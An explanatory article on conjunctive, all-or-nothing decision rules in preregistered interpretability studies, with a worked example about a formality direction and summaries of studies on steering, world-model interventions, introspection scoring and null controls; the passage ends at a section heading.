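# All-or-nothing decision rules in confirmatory interpretability studies, and how they treat near-misses

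## What is a conjunctive gate, and what does it test inside a model?

A conjunctive gate is a decision rule that a result passes only if it meets every criterion. Each criterion sets a threshold for one measured quantity, and good numbers on the other criteria can't make up for a miss. Some researchers use these gates in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. They write down several criteria before the deciding experiment and count their claim as supported only if the result passes.

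The opposite of a conjunctive gate is a compensatory rule, which lets a strong result on one criterion make up for a weak result on another. For example, a course grade that averages several exam marks is compensatory. A driving test is mostly conjunctive, since a candidate who runs a red light fails however well they park. Most of the interpretability studies with conjunctive gates are recent preprints, so they are better evidence of how the rules work than of what the field agrees on.

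### Looking for a concept inside a model

A common kind of claim is that a certain direction in a language model's activations represents a concept, such as formality. Activations are the numbers a model computes between input and output. At each layer, the model produces a long list of them for each token (a word or a piece of one), and this list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The claim means that the further this point lies along the direction, the more formal the text is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the general idea the linear representation hypothesis and reports support for it for some concepts, along with substantial evidence that others don't fit it.

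A simple way to find a candidate direction is to run the model on formal and informal texts, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, *v*, which researchers can then examine in four standard ways.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the text from the activations. If a probe can tell formal from informal text by position along *v* alone, information about formality is present there. The other three methods interfere with the computation:

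- Ablation removes something and measures what changes. Here it means replacing each activation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v* / ‖*v*‖²)*v*, which deletes the part of *h* that lies along *v*, and checking whether the model's writing becomes less formal.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. A researcher might take the part along *v* from a run on a solicitor's letter, insert it into a run on a text message, and see whether the continuation turns formal.
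- Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model writes, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push.

### Why one good number is not enough

Suppose the probe sorts formal from informal text correctly 95% of the time. The model may still not use what the probe detects. Barez and colleagues mention that information left over from earlier processing can stay in the activations although no later step uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that correlates with formality, such as long sentences. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, already quoted a warning that complex probes may infer features the network doesn't use.

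More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this gap by ranking the same internal features twice, once by how closely they matched the probe's weights and once by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer substantially more than ablating the same number of random features or of features that ranked high only on the probe list. A good probe can therefore rely partly on features that have little effect on the behaviour.

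Steering and patching test cause and effect more directly, but they can succeed for reasons unrelated to the concept. Barez and colleagues note that a steering push may move several features at once, interact nonlinearly with the rest of the computation, or reach the desired behaviour by an unintended pathway. For example, steering along a direction that lengthens sentences would make many replies sound formal. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice of comparison prompt can change the outcome of patching, and that the inserted activations can put the model into states that ordinary text would not produce. A null result from ablation can also mislead, because a model that represents formality in two places may behave the same after losing one of them.

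Each of these is a rival explanation, in which the claim is false but some of the criteria are still met. One experiment usually can't rule out every rival, but several experiments with different weaknesses can rule out more. Barez and colleagues therefore propose judging interpretability methods on five dimensions, including causal validity and stability, and hold that no single one is enough. They recommend reporting all five but don't propose an all-or-nothing verdict. Rejecting a claim because one kind of evidence fails needs its own justification, beyond the reasons for wanting several kinds.

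### Fixing the rule before seeing the data

Whoever finds *v* will have tried various layers, prompts and steering strengths and kept what worked, which is legitimate exploratory research. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, treat exploration and confirmation as equally necessary. They hold that confirmation needs a hypothesis stated in advance and data other than the data that suggested it. A confirmatory study of *v* therefore tests the claim under a rule that the researchers fixed before they saw the deciding data.

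Presenting the first kind of work as the second can mislead readers. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated how much the choices can change a result. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number shown earlier to pull a later estimate towards it, using 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher free to pick one version could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse. Her subject is the behaviour of AI agents, but the number of possible versions also grows quickly in interpretability work. Ten layers, ten steering strengths and five sets of prompts already give 500 versions of the formality experiment.

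Preregistration is the usual remedy. Researchers write down their plan and commit to it before they collect or open the data. For a claim like the one about *v*, the plan should fix four things:

- the data split, meaning which texts serve to build the direction and which serve only to test it;
- the measure, meaning what the researchers score and how;
- the threshold that each measured value must reach;
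- the decision rule that turns the separate results into one verdict.

Researchers who follow Vaccaro's template also specify the exact model version, the verbatim prompts and the grounds for excluding malformed or refused responses, and they disclose how many prompts and models they tried while piloting. A frozen rule is a decision rule that nobody may change once the deciding data are available. Freezing matters particularly for a conjunctive gate, because a small, well-meant adjustment to any one of six criteria afterwards might turn a fail into a pass.

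The word "preregistered" covers arrangements of quite different strength. For Lange and colleagues, it means having a public, time-stamped document in an independent registry such as the Open Science Framework. In machine-learning preprints, it often means something looser. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a study of when a reasoning model can safely stop early, reports that its rules were in the project's own protocol file, which the researchers hashed before the evaluation, and that no third party held a copy. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file is edited. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines how researchers grade machine-written explanations of a model's parts, likewise kept its decision rules in a file for release with the code. Its researchers appended the outcomes without editing the rules and listed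 the analyses they had not preregistered.

A private file of this kind can hold an honest author to a rule, but it gives a sceptical reader much less assurance. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was made, but it doesn't show when that was unless someone else holds a dated copy. It also doesn't rule out the existence of other files with different rules. Public version histories fall somewhere in between. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) documents its frozen rule through a chain of public commits (saved, dated versions of the project's files), including three amendments that readers can inspect.

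### The gate as a product

The formal definition is short. For each criterion *i*, let *gᵢ* equal 1 if the measured value reaches its threshold and 0 if it doesn't. With *k* criteria, the gate is

*G* = *g₁* × *g₂* × … × *gₖ*

and the claim passes only if *G* = 1. A single zero makes the product zero. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, uses exactly this form to decide whether a language model's activations match recordings of human brain activity. Jia's product has six factors: four for different kinds of evidence, one for surviving severe controls, and one for replication. A better prediction score cannot make up for a zero elsewhere in the product. Jia accepts the price, writing that the choice "trades sensitivity for interpretability": fewer claims get through, and a claim that does get through means more.

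Each criterion has a margin, which is the signed distance between the measured value and its threshold, positive on the passing side. The gate passes when the smallest margin is zero or more, so the verdict depends only on the criterion with the smallest margin. If each pass is scored 1 and each fail 0, a result that passes five of six criteria has an average score of 0.83, but the gate multiplies the scores and gives it 0. The gate closely resembles the intersection-union test in statistics, which accepts a joint claim only if each part of it passes its own test.

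The product is zero whichever criterion fails, but what the failure means depends on the kind of criterion. A support criterion concerns whether the claim is true, while a validity criterion concerns whether the measurement worked, regardless of whether the claim is true. For example, if a computer program scores the replies for formality, its agreement with human raters is a matter of validity. If the program did no better than chance, the steering results would leave the claim about *v* untested. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) includes a validity criterion for intervention experiments, a "realism" pass rate that must exceed 0.60, and treats it as a required condition instead of including it in the averaged scores. Jia checked validity in a different way, by planting an artificial signal in simulated data and confirming that the gate could pass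 when there was something to find.

Because the two sorts of failure mean different things, researchers often check validity before support. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), a study of how language models translate written theories into code, evaluates support only on valid runs, and a valid run that misses any support criterion gets the verdict NOT_SUPPORTED. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics* puts a capability gate before its main experiment, which was registered only after the agents had passed the gate.

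The order in which a study checks its criteria doesn't affect whether the gate passes, but it affects what researchers learn from a failure. If the study stops at the first failed criterion, the later ones go unmeasured, and nobody can say how close the result came to passing. Judging all the criteria together gives a margin for each one, even when the gate fails.

### Six criteria for the formality direction

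Here is a gate for the running example, with invented numbers. The researchers have a test set of 400 prompts that were not used to find *v*. A scoring program, already checked against human raters, labels each reply formal or not. Without steering, 35% of the replies are formal. All six criteria are support criteria, and the researchers judge them together.

*Effect size.* Steering with *v* must raise the share of formal replies by at least 20 percentage points. A direction that barely changes the model's behaviour may be a real trace of the concept, but claiming that it *carries* the concept would be hard to justify.

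The random-direction control requires the effect of *v* to beat the largest effect from a set of random directions of the same length by at least 15 points. A large effect for *v* means little if arbitrary directions do nearly as well. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detected a model's hidden backdoor behaviour almost perfectly. One explanation is that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

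The *wrong-concept control* addresses the suspicion that *v* really represents long sentences. The researchers use the same method to build directions for sentence length, politeness and technical vocabulary. The effect of *v* must be at least 10 points larger than that of the strongest of these directions.

*Side effects.* Accuracy on unrelated factual questions may fall by no more than 3 points under steering. A push that damages the model generally is poor evidence about one concept. (In an extreme case, where the replies turned to gibberish, the formality scores would stop meaning anything and this would become a validity problem.)

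The *held-out data* condition requires an effect of at least 15 points on kinds of text that weren't used to build *v*, such as medical questions if the researchers built *v* from business emails. Lan and colleagues list weaker steering on unfamiliar data as a known pitfall of the method.

*Second model.* The same recipe must yield an effect of at least 15 points in another model. The researchers have to repeat the recipe there because *v* has no meaning in a different model's activation space. This criterion belongs in the gate only if the claim covers more than one model, since a claim about one model could be true even if the second model handles formality differently.

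None of these thresholds follows from theory. Barez and colleagues admit as much about thresholds in their own framework, which they expect to need empirical calibration. The 10 points in the wrong-concept control could have been 8, or 12. Suppose that the researchers nevertheless freeze the rule, run the experiment, and get this:

| Criterion | Requirement (points) | Measured | Margin | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
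| Effect size | rise of at least 20 | 31 | +11 | yes |
| Random-direction control | lead of at least 15 | 25 | +10 | yes |
| Wrong-concept control | lead of at least 10 | 8 | −2 | no |
| Side effects | fall of at most 3 | 1 | +2 | yes |
| Held-out data | rise of at least 15 | 22 | +7 | yes |
| Second model | rise of at least 15 | 18 | +3 | yes |

The sentence-length direction raised the share of formal replies by 23 points, compared with 31 for *v*. That 8-point lead is 2 points short of the required 10, a shortfall of eight replies on 400 prompts. The product is therefore 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0, and under the frozen rule the claim is not supported.

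Someone who already believed in the direction will say that formal writing does have longer sentences, that some overlap between the two directions should be expected, and that even a true claim can fail one of six criteria. Someone who doubted it will look at the same six numbers and say that the failed criterion was the one designed to catch the most obvious rival explanation, and that the other five results would be much the same if *v* mostly represented length. Should eight replies out of 400 outweigh five passes? If they do under the rule, what have we learned about the direction?

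## What have published gates required, and how did they come out?

The formality gate failed on one criterion out of six, by 2 points. Published gates have had less clear-cut results. One failed on three of its five criteria and exceeded its main limit almost fivefold, and at least one of the criteria it met was almost certain to be met. Another passed even though one of its three test models fell short. The studies are mostly unreviewed preprints, two of them by single authors.

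### Finding a structure, then trying to use it

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a small transformer (25.7 million parameters) that answers questions about cause and effect. Each question comes from an invented "world" with its own causal rules. In a confounded world, the correlation between two quantities is misleading, as when a medicine looks harmful only because the sickest patients take it. On unfamiliar confounded worlds, the model follows the correlation, although a linear probe can recover the causal structure from its activations. Xun tried to use this unused information to correct the model's answers. The plan was to detect when the model needs correction, locate the layers and token positions that matter, and change the activations there.

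Xun turned the plan into a series of gates and froze each one before collecting its data. The protocol also included a prewritten sentence for each outcome, which Xun committed to publishing if that outcome occurred. The hashes are in the project's own audit log, not in a public registry.

Success is measured by a release rate:

*R* = (Δ_intervention − Δ_same) / (Δ_zero − Δ_same)

Each Δ is the change in the model's answer per unit change in the supposed cause. Δ_same is its value with the evidence intact, Δ_zero is its value after Xun sets the evidence in the activations to zero, and Δ_intervention is its value under the intervention. An *R* of 1 means the intervention reproduces the whole shift, and 0 means it has no effect. Because *R* becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, Xun counts a world as measurable only if the denominator's absolute value is at least 0.05.

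All three of the opening gates failed. The first tested whether the readable information was coupled to behaviour, and it required 25 of 50 worlds to be measurable, but only 11 were. This looks closer to a failed validity criterion than to the missing coupling Xun infers, since the other 39 worlds gave no usable ratio. On the 11 that did, three of the five sites had mean release rates of about 0.8.

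The second gate compared the activation geometry of confounded worlds with that of their unconfounded counterparts. The similarity score had to reach 0.7 and came out between 0.061 and 0.068. The threshold is odd, because scores within a single family of worlds averaged only 0.431, so a typical pair of closely related worlds would also have failed. The result would have failed under any sensible threshold, but a score of 0.5 would have been hard to interpret, because it would have failed the gate while exceeding the within-family average.

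The third gate required a probe to keep working on kinds of worlds that Xun had left out of its training. The probe's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.962 on familiar kinds and 0.366 on the worst of the omitted ones. On CLadder, an outside benchmark of causal questions, the probe ranked the cases backwards.

In a strict series, the first failure would have ended the project. Xun had instead written a branch for each failure, and the branches led to the next design: since reading the information out had not worked, the next stage would intervene on the activations. This localization stage copied activations into a confounded world from a counterpart in which the model behaves correctly. It passed everything:

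- At least 40 worlds had to qualify for the test, and 48 of the 608 that Xun screened did.
- In each of two paired comparisons with control sites, the 97.5% confidence interval for the lead had to exclude zero. The leads were 0.563 and 0.854, and the lower ends of the intervals were 0.393 and 0.609.
- The mean release rate at the best site had to reach 0.5, and it was 0.889.

These are comfortable margins, and a preregistered check that shifted the guard by 0.01 either way didn't change the verdicts on the two comparisons. However, the result covers only the 7.9% of screened worlds that qualified. The transplant also needs activations from a case that already comes out right, which a practical method wouldn't have and the release stage couldn't use.

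### Two passes inside a failed gate

For the release stage, Xun built a detector to decide whether a world needed help. If the detector fired, the pipeline added a fixed direction to the activations at the chosen site. Otherwise, the model answered as usual.

The main criterion comes from a straight line. For each confounded world, Xun compared the effect implied by the model's answers with the true causal effect and fitted

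implied effect = *a* × true effect + *b*

A perfect model would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The intercept *b* captures a constant pull towards the correlation, and the gate required the pipeline to bring it down to 0.08 or less. There were five criteria in all:

| Criterion | Requirement | Observed | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining pull (*b*) | at most 0.08 | 0.382 | no |
| Stability on confounded worlds | slope *a* changes by at most 0.10, and correlation above 0.40 | change of 0.0, correlation 0.63 | yes |
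| Answers with the wrong sign | at most 14 of 27, and *p* below 0.05 | 25 of 27, no *p*-value | no |
| Damage on ordinary worlds | slope falls by at most 0.05 | about 0.004 | yes |
| False triggers on ordinary worlds | at most 2% | 6.9% to 7.3% | no |

The slope change was exactly 0.0 because the detector never fired in 2,400 answers on confounded worlds, the worlds the pipeline was designed for. The pipeline behaved like the untouched model there and passed the stability criterion only because it never intervened. The damage criterion is slightly more informative, since the detector fired on about 7% of answers on ordinary worlds, but the intervention still ran too rarely to have many chances to do harm.

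Counting passes would have been misleading here. If Xun had disconnected the detector, the false-trigger rate would have dropped to zero, and the pipeline would have passed that criterion along with stability and damage. It would have scored three out of five, while the real pipeline scored two.

The gate returned the right verdict, but Xun first explained it wrongly, logging that the injection disturbed the model's behaviour without benefit. Only the records of individual answers showed that no injection had occurred on the confounded worlds, and Xun then added a correction. The five criteria limited false triggers on ordinary worlds but set no minimum for triggers on confounded ones, which the analysis counted only as a diagnostic. If that count had been a validity criterion, it would have failed first, and the release claim would have been treated as untested.

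### The same test without the detector

The detector alone may have caused the failure, or the direction may have been inadequate as well. Xun registered an amendment, again before collecting the data, to remove the detector and inject a direction on every question, at half strength and at full strength. Xun now computed the direction separately for each question.

This time the intervention ran, and it helped a little. The intercept fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, which is still more than three times the limit. Wrong-sign answers fell from 25 to 21 of 27. Ordinary worlds again showed no damage. But the slope *a*, which should be 1, dropped from 0.82 to 0.57, and the correlation fell to 0.33. Both values would have failed the stability criterion under the previous gate's limits, so the earlier pass was not evidence of how the injection would behave once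 it was switched on.

The result was read as "no margin", one of the three main readings the amendment allowed. For that reading, the frozen rule forbade a planned follow-up experiment, and Xun didn't run it. The reading also triggered the prepared conclusion that the whole family of linear directions at this site is bounded.

That sentence is rather strong for the evidence. Xun describes the response as levelling off, but tested only two injection strengths above zero. The first half of the dose lowered the intercept by 0.071 and the second by 0.047, so the decline slowed but hardly levelled off. A stronger injection might have lowered the intercept further, though with increasing damage to the slope. Writing a conclusion in advance stops an author from making it more favourable afterwards, but the conclusion may still not follow from the data. In the limitations, Xun more carefully confines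 the claim to single-site, additive, linear interventions in one small model.

One advantage of the study's separate gates was that the localization claim, which had its own criteria, could stand after release failed. A single gate for "we can find this structure and use it" would have returned 0, and someone who read only the verdict would not have learned that localization had succeeded.

### Strict scoring in a larger model

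The gap between having information and using it also occurs in much larger models. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, asked models that take images as input for a spatial fact, such as how many chairs a scene contains. Separately, they asked a question that required applying a described change to that fact. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion parameters, gave the starting fact correctly in 100 of 160 cases but failed the longer question in 50 of those. When Zhang and Lu put the correct fact into the prompt, the model solved all 50.

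A rival explanation is that any mention of the right word would help. To test this, Zhang and Lu ran a matched control on 47 scenes, in which the prompt contained the same correct word but marked it as irrelevant. The 9B model answered correctly in 37 scenes when the fact was supplied as the starting state and in 9 under the control, and the 27B model in 47 and 14. The smallest model, at 4B, did no better with the fact (9) than under the control (10). Zhang and Lu also injected candidate information about the state directly into activations at selected sites, but this didn't reproduce the benefit of supplying the fact in words. Xun's injections likewise didn't make a readable fact usable.

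Their benchmark also contains a small conjunction. Many of its claims come in matched pairs, one true of the scene and one false, and a pair counts only if the model judges both correctly. A model that calls everything true gets half of these claims right and none of the pairs. On questions about transformed scenes, Qwen3.5-9B scored 60.7% on single claims and 30.8% on pairs. (The first figure also includes claims that the evidence can't settle, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

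Those undecidable claims show that even a strict conjunction catches only the faults its criteria cover. Zhang and Lu fine-tuned the model with their own method, and its pair score on questions that combine several observations rose from 39.9% to 96.1%. Its score on all claims fell from 48.6% to 45.3%, because it answered "unknown" less often when the evidence was insufficient. The pair rule is the stricter measure, but the pair score didn't reflect this decline at all because no pair contains an undecidable claim.

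### All five metrics, but only 80% of the cases

Xun's gates require all of a handful of study-wide results to pass. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, count a case as passing only if it meets every criterion, but they allow some cases to fail.

Their subject is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Here, two discs move and collide in a square arena, and the network carries a state of 192 numbers from one time step to the next. The claim is that changing this state once, along only four directions, can make the network predict what would have happened if a disc had been moving slightly faster or slower. After the change, the network must predict the next 12 steps with no further help.

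To find the directions, Liu and Chen ran pairs of simulations that were identical until one velocity changed. For each pair, they subtracted one network state from the other at that moment, then extracted the directions that accounted for most of the differences. A linear formula then used the current positions and velocities and the requested change to calculate coordinates along those directions. In development, one and two directions failed, and four was the smallest number on the preregistered list that passed. Liu and Chen then froze the procedure and applied it to three newly trained networks.

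They checked validity first. If a network couldn't predict the altered future when the new velocity arrived through its ordinary input, a failed intervention would say little about the four directions. All 18 of these checks on the new networks passed. The main rule then had four levels:

1. A single case passes only if all five error measures are within their limits. They cover the altered velocity, 13 quantities calculated from the positions and velocities of both discs (such as the distance between them), the 12 predicted steps, whatever should have stayed the same, and consistency with the physics. The run must also be numerically sound and free of outside help.
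2. A group of 256 cases passes if at least 80% of them pass. The group's median on each measure must also be within the limit, every run must be sound, and the control interventions must behave as they should.
3. A network passes if it passes in two groups, one without collisions and one in which the discs collide and the change affects what happens later.
4. The claim passes if at least two of the three networks do.

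| New network | Cases passed, no collision | Cases passed, collision | Network passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | yes |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | yes |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | no |

The claim passed because two of the three networks did. The third failed in the group without collisions, where 182 cases were acceptable on all five measures at once and 205 were needed. Its median on each measure was within the limit. The shortfall may be partly because the limit on the error over the 12 steps is about half as large in this group (0.287 against 0.551), even though the group sounds easier.

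The verdict depends heavily on the level at which the rule allows failures. If Liu and Chen had required all three networks to pass, the same data would have failed. If they had pooled the two groups, the third network would have reached 84.2% and passed. If they had required every case to pass, only one of the six groups would have passed. A reader told only that the study "required five metrics jointly" could easily imagine a much harsher test than the one Liu and Chen ran.

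The rule assesses control interventions separately, and a side test that Liu and Chen ran during development shows why this is necessary. They tried to change a disc's position instead of its velocity. The intended intervention met the basic prediction requirements in all three networks at every size of change, but so did a random intervention of the same strength and no intervention at all. The limits were probably too loose for changes this small. On the scales from the velocity test, leaving out even the largest shift would count as an error of at most 0.36, below the limit of 0.389 for the edited quantity in the group without collisions. No network met the requirement that the intended intervention outperform the alternatives, so Liu and Chen don't extend their claim to positions.

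For velocities the controls did their job. Random interventions of equal strength passed in none of the three new networks.

### Four criteria for every answer

A conjunction can also serve simply to score answers, with no gate at the end. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models can notice changes to their own activations. Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, took a direction that represents a concept such as "dust", added it to the activations of one of Anthropic's Claude models, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Another Claude model judged each answer. An answer counted as a success only if it met all four criteria:

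- it says that there is an injected thought;
- it identifies the concept correctly;
- it reports the detection before it mentions the concept;
- it is coherent.

Lindsey calls this introspective awareness, though later discussions sometimes call it "strict introspection". Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

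Each criterion excludes a particular kind of answer that could be mistaken for a success. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, then remarked that the ocean was calm. The concept had clearly affected the text, but the model hadn't reported it. In another trial, the model denied an injection, used the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, noticed that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought. The timing criterion rejects that answer because the model could have inferred the concept from its own words.

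The criteria also conflict, because a weak injection leaves the text coherent but often goes unnoticed, while a strong one makes the concept prominent but the text incoherent. Successes are most common at two intermediate strengths. A researcher who scored only coherence or only mentions of the concept would have no reason to focus on those strengths.

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion can exclude many answers that a looser test would count. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

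This is a scoring rule and not a confirmatory gate. Lindsey set no success rate at which the claim would stand or fall, and the 20% comes from the layer and strength that worked best. The claim is also only that models can sometimes do this. For a claim of that sort, one success in five may be plenty if false alarms are close to zero, whereas Liu and Chen's rule would reject a group with the same rate outright. (No false alarms in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

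The same paper defines introspective awareness by four further criteria, which are separate from its scoring rule. The model's description must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, be reached by an internal route, and draw on an internal representation of that state as the model's own. Lindsey says the experiments don't directly demonstrate the last criterion, so an answer can satisfy the whole scoring rule while that part of the definition has only indirect support.

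A joint score also hides which criterion limits a model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same effect, cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning brought detection of injections to as much as 95.5% and identification of the concept to 71.2%. The separate figures show that identifying the concept is the harder task.

### How the rules differ

The number of criteria in a gate depends on how they are listed. Xun's release gate lists five, but two of them contain two conditions each, so there are seven ways to fail. Liu and Chen refer to five metrics, but each group must also meet the 80% requirement, keep five medians within their limits and pass the controls. One study of operation transfer multiplies twelve components. Splitting or merging lines in a table changes the count without changing how hard the test is, so a result such as "passed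 five of six" is hard to interpret without knowing the six criteria.

The thresholds have different origins too. Some are statistical, like Xun's requirement that a confidence interval exclude zero, which requires a real effect but sets no minimum size. Others are round numbers somebody picked, such as a release rate of 0.5 or a pass rate of 80%. Xun states the limit of 0.08 on the intercept without deriving it. Liu and Chen's five error limits run to five decimal places and look calibrated, and the scales behind them came from 128 simulated cases set aside for the purpose. A calibrated limit is less arbitrary, but as the position test showed, it can still be too loose for a new kind of change. The control comparisons are probably the easiest thresholds to defend, because the intervention has to beat something specific.

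An "all" requirement may apply to the results of a whole study, to each network or to each answer, and it is much harder to meet at some of these levels than at others. An occasional bad case does not undermine Liu and Chen's claim, but in Xun's release gate a single criterion over its limit fails the stage.

The gates differ most in what follows a failure. In Lindsey's experiment, a failed answer lowers a percentage. Liu and Chen's rule allowed one network to fail, and one did. The claim would have failed if a second network had. In Xun's project, the early failures led to a different branch, and the last one cancelled an experiment.

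## Why can one failed criterion override many passes?

In the formality example, *v* met five criteria and missed the one that compared it with a direction for sentence length. It would probably have met the same five if it represented sentence length instead of formality, so those passes can't show which of the two it represents.

As a rough example, suppose *v* has a 90% chance of meeting each of the five criteria whether it represents formality or length. Its chance of meeting the wrong-concept control is 90% if it represents formality but 10% if it represents length. Suppose also that someone initially thinks formality is three times as likely as length. Each of the five passes multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so the passes don't change the odds, and fifty more like them wouldn't either. The failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, which changes them from 3 to 1 in favour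 of formality to 3 to 1 against. This calculation counts only whether *v* failed, not by how much.

The five passes still count against other rivals, but evidence against one rival doesn't carry over to another. A single failure can override many passes if the failed criterion is the only one that excludes some plausible rival and a true claim would have met it, though neither condition is guaranteed.

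### A perfect score for an empty description

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) contains an extreme case of a good but meaningless score. The study concerns software that proposes simplified descriptions of physical systems. A useful simplification keeps a few variables and predicts their future from those variables alone. Physicists call this property closure, and it is a natural criterion for accepting a simplification.

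The researchers tested a simplification that discards all information about the system's state by replacing every state with zero. It predicts that zero will stay zero, which is always correct. On 129 chaotic systems from a public benchmark, it met the closure criterion 124 times. The five failures occurred only because the calculation ran into a division by zero or an undefined value, and a version that skipped that step passed on all 129.

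More data would not have helped, because the empty description predicts itself perfectly however long anyone watches. The researchers instead added a second criterion. They reconstructed the full state from the simplified variables and checked how well certain observable quantities, which they had chosen beforehand, survived the round trip:

preservation = 1 − (squared error of the reconstructed observables) / (squared spread of the true observables)

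A description that keeps everything scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Passing required a score above 0.5, and the empty description failed on all 129 systems.

To check that the two criteria together didn't reject everything, the researchers built 24 systems with a known correct simplification. In these systems, some variables change slowly while others die away fast, and the correct simplification keeps the slow ones. Each system also came with three null candidates, which are simplifications known to be worthless. Closure alone accepted 47 of the 72 nulls. The two criteria together accepted none of the nulls and all 24 correct simplifications.

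For one of these slow–fast systems, the study gives the scores of each null:

| Null candidate | Closure error (limit 0.25) | Preservation (must exceed 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything set to zero | 0.000 | −0.54 |
| Only the fast variables | 0.000 | −0.50 |
| A random selection of directions | 2.167 | 0.18 |

The first two nulls have perfect closure, so any compensatory rule that let closure make up for poor preservation could wrongly accept them. The table also shows that preservation alone would have rejected all three nulls, which made closure redundant against them, though the study doesn't stress this.

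Closure probably matters more for candidates that are nearly right. When the researchers tilted a correct simplification towards the fast variables, it failed the pair of criteria once the tilt reached 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) in the systems where the fast and slow variables differed most. A tilt that small should lose little information about the observables, so the simplification presumably failed on closure.

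The clean separation occurred only in the constructed systems, with simplifications that the researchers supplied. When the software had to estimate the correct simplification, the pair accepted 17 of 24. On the chaotic benchmark, it accepted nothing, including the software's serious proposals. A rule that rejects everything also rejects every null, so the 24 acceptances matter as much as the 72 rejections.

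### Redundant criteria, and criteria the claim doesn't imply

Suppose the formality gate had two held-out tests, one on medical questions and one on legal letters, and *v* passed the first and narrowly missed the second. Held-out data should exclude the rival explanation that *v* works only on the kind of text it came from. The medical result already counts heavily against that explanation. The legal result might be a reason to narrow the claim, but it would not make the excluded explanation plausible again.

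Redundancy can also make a list of passes look stronger than it is. Three criteria that all measure whether steering raises the formality score will tend to pass together, so all three rule out little more than one would. A gate's strictness depends on how many different rival explanations its criteria can rule out.

The other exception arises when a claim can be true without meeting the criterion. An obvious case is a claim about only one model, which can be true even if it fails the second-model criterion. A less obvious case comes from an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* on matching the activations of two language models. Each candidate is a map, a formula that converts one model's activations into the other's. The researchers first scored each map in two ways. *R*² measures how well the map reproduces the second model's activations on new text. Linear CKA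 measures how similar the two sets of activations are overall, and its calculation doesn't involve the map.

When the researchers rotated a correct map at random, the median *R*² fell from 0.82 to −0.96, while the median CKA stayed at 0.61. Their initial rule accepted a map if either score exceeded 0.5, and it accepted 12 of 20 deliberately wrong maps. Two of the 20 passed on *R*² and 12 passed on CKA, so a rule that required both scores would have accepted only 2.

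But requiring both would have been wrong in a different way, because in one of the four pairings of models, CKA was too low even for the correct map, and the map still worked. The researchers established this by changing the first model's activations, converting the change with the map, applying it to the second model, and comparing the effects on the two models' outputs. All four correct maps passed this test, and none of the 20 wrong ones did. A correct map doesn't imply a high CKA, so including CKA in an all-or-nothing rule would add false fails without testing the map.

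### A criterion that rejected every null

The study's third interpretability setting used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of them active at any moment. A feature counted as linked to a token if, when the feature was active, that token came next more than four times as often as usual. All 16 null features the researchers tested failed this enrichment criterion.

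They then took the 150 most enriched features in each of four setups and tested a stronger claim, that each feature contributes specifically to predicting its token. If it does, removing the feature should harm predictions of that token more than other predictions. Of the 600 features, 405 were testable. Removal had the expected effect for 45% of those 405, compared with 0.5% of matched controls, which were similarly active features linked to other tokens.

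Enrichment is therefore evidence, since the gap between 45% and 0.5% is large. But a feature can meet the criterion without having the role its name suggests, and the 16 nulls did not reveal this. None scored above 1.2 against a threshold of 4, so they represented only very weak alternative explanations. They did not include the plausible alternative that the feature is active near the token but contributes little to predicting it.

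Failing the removal test alone isn't decisive for the other 55%, though. When the researchers activated each feature where it was normally silent, the effect supported 100 of the 222 features that had failed. A rule requiring both effects would accept 162 of the 405 features (40%), while a rule accepting either would pass 70%.

The removal test was also more reliable in some setups than in others. The researchers checked it with directions that should have strongly affected the chosen token. The test detected 90% of them in the two setups with the smaller model. In one setup with the larger model, 93% of these directions had the wrong relative effect, so a feature might have failed there because the measurement was faulty. In the two smaller-model setups, where the test was reliable, the support rate was 40% for enriched features and zero for the controls.

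These figures aren't strictly confirmatory. The researchers had committed to a written plan before the first run with matched controls, which gave 46% against 7%. After seeing that result, they changed several parts of the pipeline, including how they chose each feature's token and how they removed the feature. The study lists the changes, and the gap was large under both versions.

### Proving that every part must pass

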